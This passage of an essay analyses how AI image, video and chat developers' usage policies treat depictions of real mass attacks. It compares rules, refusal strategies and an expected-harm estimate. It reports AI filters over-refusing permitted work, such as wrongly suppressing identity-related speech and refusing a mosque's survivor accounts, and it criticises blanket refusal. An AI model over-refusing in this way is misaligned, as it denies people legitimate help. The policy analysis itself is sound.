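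Communities that record attacks on themselves may lose the most, because they write about violence and their identity can affect how a filter treats them. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services and found them more likely to wrongly suppress speech when it concerned an identity group. They were also more likely to flag non-Christian content as violent or hateful. If current filters have the same fault, a mosque in Christchurch that asked a model to edit its members' accounts of the 2019 attack could be refused repeatedly, while a fan of the attacker could get a picture of him playing with a kitten.

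## What developers forbid, and the options for refusal

Most developers' written rules would not clearly forbid the kitten picture, because it shows no violence. The mosque's request would not break them either, so refusing it would be a filter error.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Most of Anthropic's changes clarify existing rules, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers xAI's chatbot Grok. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to many of the company's products, while its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* set out what its chatbot should avoid producing. The table also includes the image generator Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and those of two video generators from Chinese companies, Kling AI's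 *Community Guidelines* (2026) and Dreamina's *Community Guidelines*.

| Developer | Violence and terrorism | Real people | Exceptions for news, art or education |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no use for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | no use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | only for approved partners, case by case |
| Google | nothing that facilitates terrorism; Gemini should avoid "sensational, shocking, or gratuitous violence" | no undisclosed impersonation, of the living or the dead, in order to deceive | possible for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic" reasons |
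| Anthropic | nothing that serves to "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence" | no impersonation that misleads people | parody, satire and fiction, if clearly disclosed, under the impersonation rule |
| SpaceXSI | no "pro-terrorist activities" | no deceptive impersonation, and no portraying people "in a false light" | none |
| Midjourney | no gore, including "images of shooting or bombing someone" | no images of real people that could serve to harass or defame | none |
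| Kling AI | no "inciting, promoting, or glorifying violence" | nothing that "insults the deceased" | none |
| Dreamina | nothing that "promotes, normalizes, or glorifies extreme violence or suffering" | no statements meant to mock or humiliate someone | education, documentary, art, satire, fiction and news |

None of these companies has a separate rule for depictions of real attacks. Most forbid promoting or glorifying violence, which does not rule out the newspaper's floor plan, the teacher's street or the scene in the storeroom.

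The clip that shows an attacker as a hero should be the easiest of the five requests to refuse, but it fits the wording surprisingly badly. Anthropic forbids glorifying *graphic* violence, and a flattering portrait set to music may contain none. Another clause in the same policy, against celebrating people's suffering, would probably cover a clip that displays the number of dead. OpenAI forbids using its services for terrorism or violence without explaining whether making a picture counts as such a use. Its older guidance, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, was more specific and ruled out "content glorifying terrorism or terrorist organizations". But many of the attackers whom fans admire belonged to no organisation and had no clear political aim. (Researchers have started to study such people alongside terrorists. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent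 Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) introduces a report that compares how four categories of violent actor misuse AI.)

Dreamina's rule fits best. It forbids promoting dangerous individuals, including people who cause "serial or mass violence", so even the kitten picture would break it.

Midjourney's rule against gore depends on what the picture shows, and it also covers private and deleted images. A storyboard frame of someone being shot would count as gore even if the film honoured the victims. A heroic portrait without blood would not, although Midjourney could still remove it as offensive.

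Only the two Chinese companies mention imitation. Kling AI forbids content about unlawful acts that may "enable imitation of such activities", and Dreamina cites preventing imitation as a reason to remove content that promotes crime. The other companies may well want to prevent imitation too, but their rules could be justified on other grounds.

Companies differ most over exceptions. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the company's exceptions, mentions journalism but adds that the update did not change how Google enforces its rules. OpenAI reserves exceptions for particular partners, and a local newspaper is unlikely to be one. The newspaper may not need an exception, since nothing in OpenAI's policy clearly bans a floor plan. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI also says it aims to allow neutral questions about violence for factual,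 historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out detailed instructions.

Users cannot predict refusals from the written rules alone. Anthropic tells them that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", admitting that its safeguards sometimes stop permitted work.

National law can forbid more than a developer's own rules do. New Zealand's bans on Christchurch material also cover newly made works. SpaceXSI has no general rule against graphic violence, but it forbids users from generating content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. A recreation banned in New Zealand would therefore break SpaceXSI's policy there, but the company might allow it elsewhere.

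### Five requests under four policies

A developer that wanted a specific rule on real attacks could choose from four broad policies. The table shows how each would probably handle the five requests.

| Request | Refuse all depictions | Refuse by content | Decide by context and user | Allow creation, limit distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's floor plan | refuse | draw it, without details that would help a new attacker | draw it | draw it and let the paper publish it |
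| Teacher's street reconstruction | refuse | make it | make it | make it and let the teacher share it with a label |
| Scene with two survivors | refuse | write it | write it | write it and let the writer share it |
| Video from the attacker's viewpoint | refuse | refuse | make it for a court's expert, refuse a fan | make it, but keep it private |
| Clip of the attacker as a hero | refuse | refuse | refuse nearly everyone | make it, but keep it private |

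### Refusing everything

The best argument for a blanket rule is that it needs no judgement about motives or taste. Everyone gets the same answer, whether or not a clip is ironic or a user who claims to be a teacher really is one. A developer can explain the rule in a sentence. It would also block depictions that glorify attacks but that a more selective filter might miss.

The rule is broader than it looks, because depictions include text. A chatbot that followed it strictly could not describe what happened at Columbine or summarise the evidence from a trial. It would refuse three of the five requests even though there is very little reason to think that answering them would lead to imitation.

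A ban on depicting real attacks also would not cover invented massacres, although the research on *13 Reasons Why* suggests that people can imitate fiction too.

OpenAI has moved away from blanket refusals in other areas. Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour at the time, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* why the company was replacing blanket refusals on sensitive subjects with more precise limits aimed at real-world harm. The post concerned image generation in general, including pictures of public figures.

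### Refusing by content

A developer could instead refuse only depictions that glorify an attack, take the attacker's viewpoint, or show a method that someone could use. This would still allow most news, teaching and drama, and users would not have to prove who they are.

The three features have different justifications. Leaving out a usable method makes sense whether or not depictions inspire anyone. The case against glorification is a reasonable inference from other research. The case against the attacker's viewpoint is largely an assumption, and this part of the rule would hinder a court's expert.

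Glorification is also hard to define. Adobe describes it as representing something as admirable, "especially unjustifiably", and lists exceptions for documentary, educational and fine-art content, but someone still has to decide what is unjustifiable. A screenwriter may need an attacker to be charming in the opening scenes because the real one charmed the people around him. If a model evaluates each scene separately, it may refuse them without taking the script's ending into account.

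Jokes cause the opposite problem, because a filter will let a clip through if it misses the reference, as it easily could with the DJ video.

A model that refuses by content can still fulfill part of a request. It could move the viewpoint from the attacker to a bystander, or draw the newspaper's floor plan without showing the locks and cameras of a school that is still in use. Most users with a good purpose could work with these changes. The model should list its changes, though, since an editor who doesn't know about them may publish a misleading diagram.

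### Deciding by context and user

Requests for video from the attacker's point of view are the best reason to consider who is asking, because a rule based only on the video's content would treat a court and a fan of the attacker the same way.

Developers already have some ways to tell users apart. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for approved applicants in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a similar programme could cover newsrooms, courts and film companies. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes stricter safeguards for users who may be under 18. Age is relevant because many of the people behind fandom-linked attacks and plots were teenagers. But Ekō's test of Sora 2 showed that a stricter setting for minors does not always work.

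Developers may learn more from a user's history than from a single request. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over time, even when each message seems harmless. A user who asks for 300 pictures of Columbine, all flattering the attackers, and also talks about hating his classmates is more worrying than someone who asks for one picture, perhaps for an essay.

Even a good system for detecting dangerous users would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a million people ask a model about attacks, and 100 of them are dangerous. If the system flags 90% of the dangerous users and only 1% of the others, it will flag 90 dangerous people and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags would be dangerous. That might be accurate enough for showing a message about where to get help, but it is far too inaccurate to justify calling the police without further review.

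If developers allow sensitive depictions only for approved users, the people who already have the fewest alternatives will get the most refusals, because a large newspaper can apply for approval much more easily than a student or a mosque's volunteer archivist can. Developers would also have to monitor everyone else's requests, and a survivor writing about an attack may not want a company to examine those conversations for signs of danger.

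### Allowing creation but limiting distribution

If depictions do most of their harm by spreading, a developer could let people make them but restrict how they are shared. A writer could then draft an awful scene and discard it without any stranger seeing it.

Dreamina already separates creation from promotion to some extent. It keeps certain violent and graphic content out of its public Gallery, although people can still find it by searching or following the account that posted it. This would do more to protect a 14-year-old who has never heard of an attack than to stop fans from finding a clip of it.

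A developer can also make its videos traceable. Before OpenAI closed Sora, it put visible and invisible signals in every video and kept search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*. A platform that could read these signals might automatically limit generated clips of attackers.

The main objection is that a developer loses control once the user downloads the file. Enforcement then depends on other companies, whose record is mixed. On 21 October 2026 GPAHE accused TikTok of failing to enforce its own rules against recreations of attacks, and only eight days later GPAHE announced the removals described earlier. TikTok could evidently act quickly, but an outside group had to find material its moderation had missed.

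This policy also needs a rule about which depictions may spread, because a newspaper's diagram is useless if the paper can't publish it. The developer could at least look at the finished work before deciding.

Limiting distribution also does nothing about the effect on the maker. If rehearsing an attack in a realistic game turns out to be dangerous, the maker can still rehearse it in a game that is kept private.

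### Estimating the extra attacks

The imitation argument comes down to a multiplication:

*E = N × p × s*

E is the expected number of extra attacks from a depiction. N is the number of susceptible people who see it, p is how much seeing it raises each one's probability of committing an attack, and s is the share of that effect that would not have occurred without the depiction. If similar material would have produced nine tenths of the effect anyway, s is 0.1.

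Real footage is so easy to find that s must often be low. *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025) describes websites that host thousands of videos of terrorist violence. The sites are free and have no safety features for children, and most let visitors download videos or share them on social media. CBS News' *Hundreds of Instagram accounts push graphic real-life violence to millions* reports that extremely violent videos are also easy to reach on Instagram. But a video of a killing doesn't necessarily replace a clip that romanticizes an attacker, which may appeal to viewers for different reasons.

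Suppose a hero clip gets 50,000 viewers, 2% of whom are susceptible, so N is 1,000. If s is 0.1, the expected number of extra attacks is 1,000 × p × 0.1, or 100p. This estimate therefore depends on p, which nobody has measured.

A rough ceiling for p can be calculated from the West Point count, which averages about six completed fandom-linked attacks a year. Suppose the fandom has 10,000 members who each watch 500 depictions of attackers a year, or five million viewings in total. If those viewings alone caused all six attacks, each viewing would add 6 ÷ 5,000,000, or 1.2 in a million, to the probability of an attack.

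The table applies this ceiling and two lower values to the hypothetical clip. The last column shows the result if a generator's users made 1,000 such clips a year.

| Added probability per viewing (p) | Extra attacks from one clip | Extra attacks from 1,000 clips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in a million | 0.00012 | 0.12 a year, or one every eight years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years |
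| 0 | 0 | 0 |

We cannot tell from current evidence whether refusing these clips would prevent closer to one attack every eight years or one every thousand years. The higher rate would be an excellent reason to refuse, but the lower one would hardly matter beside the policy's other effects.

The ceiling could be wrong. If 100,000 members watched as much, it would fall to 0.12 in a million. It would rise if investigators have missed many of the attacks, or if recent clips influence people who attack years from now. The calculation also leaves out any harm a clip might do by drawing newcomers into the fandom.

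Comparing two depictions is easier than estimating the effect of one. Suppose the newspaper's floor plan reaches 20 susceptible readers, and s is only 0.01 because the attack has already had so much coverage. The expected number of extra attacks is then 0.2p, compared with 100p for the hero clip. If p is the same for both, the clip is 500 times as dangerous, whatever the value of p. The real difference may be larger, since a flattering clip probably has a higher p than a floor plan. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about which request to refuse first, even without knowing whether refusing it will save anyone.

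In the formula, refusing glorifying content mainly removes depictions with a high p, while limiting distribution lowers N. A developer has little control over s, because it depends on what other companies allow and what is already online.

### Severity and precaution

Some people would reject these calculations and say that developers should refuse without waiting for proof, because a massacre is irreversible and its victims never agreed to bear the risk. Proof could take a very long time, given how many attacks researchers would need to count. The person who wanted a hero clip loses a little entertainment, which is trivial next to even a small chance of several deaths.

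But if the severity of a possible massacre were enough by itself to justify refusal, it would also justify suppressing news and film. News reports and well-known films reach far more susceptible people than most generated clips do, and attackers have used both, as the Greenwood and Hillsborough cases show. Very few people would accept a rule against anything that might contribute to a massacre, however improbably, because newspapers would have to stop reporting attacks and cinemas would have to stop showing *Polytechnique*.

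A defender of precaution can reply that journalism and serious films are valuable, whereas a clip celebrating a murderer is worth almost nothing. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on the value of what is refused as well as on how terrible an attack would be. Precaution then supports refusing the clip but gives very little support to refusing the floor plan.

Another reply is that societies have long lived with news and film, while lifelike generated video is new, and a developer can loosen a strict rule later but cannot undo an attack. This argument seems reasonable for features nobody has studied, such as an interactive recreation in which the user plays the attacker. However, a temporary rule needs a review date and a plan to collect evidence, or it will probably become permanent.

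Refusal also has risks. It could keep survivors' testimony out of research, and it might send a lonely teenager from a chatbot that could suggest getting help to a forum where people admire killers. Nobody knows how often that would happen, but anyone who takes the unproven harms of depicting attacks seriously should do the same for those of refusing.

### Reasons that do not depend on imitation

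A developer could reject the imitation argument and still refuse some of these requests. A parent who comes across a video of their child's murderer dancing at the school suffers whether or not anyone copies the attack. This harm doesn't depend on the video reaching a rare viewer who might become violent, but the family usually has to see it or hear about it, so limiting distribution would prevent much of the harm.

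OpenAI blocked depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora after his family objected that the videos misrepresented him and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to BHRRC's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails*. The families of people killed in attacks are mostly private citizens, who would find it much harder to get a company's attention. A developer could give them a simple way to ask it to block depictions of a victim.

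A related reason is the dignity of the dead, which can apply even when no relative finds out. Many people think it is wrong to make a joke of a murdered child, even in private. OpenAI asked Sora users who uploaded photographs of people to confirm that those people had consented, but a dead victim cannot consent. Kling AI forbids exploiting the victims of real disasters "through parody or entertainment". That would rule out cruel jokes, but a feature film is also entertainment, so a strict reading might rule out the storeroom scene if the two survivors were real people. A better rule would distinguish mocking victims from portraying them seriously.

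Developers have reason to refuse even some respectful depictions, such as the invented portraits of Holocaust victims, because they can deceive people. The danger is most immediate during an attack, when a false picture of the gunman's position could send people towards him. Google's guidelines for Gemini mention inaccurate news about ongoing violence. The teacher's reconstruction of the street, made years later, is much less risky if it is labelled and the pupils know which details are guesses.

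Whether a depiction is harassment depends on who receives it. BHRRC describes a woman who received generated images of herself as the victim of horrific violence. Someone could do the same to an attack survivor, or send a bereaved father a picture that would be harmless in a film's storyboard. A model often has no information about where a picture will go. It can refuse when the user reveals an intent to harass, and the developer can suspend the account after a complaint.

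These reasons don't justify giving survivors or families a veto over every depiction. Relatives of the same victim may disagree, and some survivors want to recreate what they saw. The reconstruction of the bar in Hanau was probably painful for some families to watch, but it addressed a question that prosecutors had left open.
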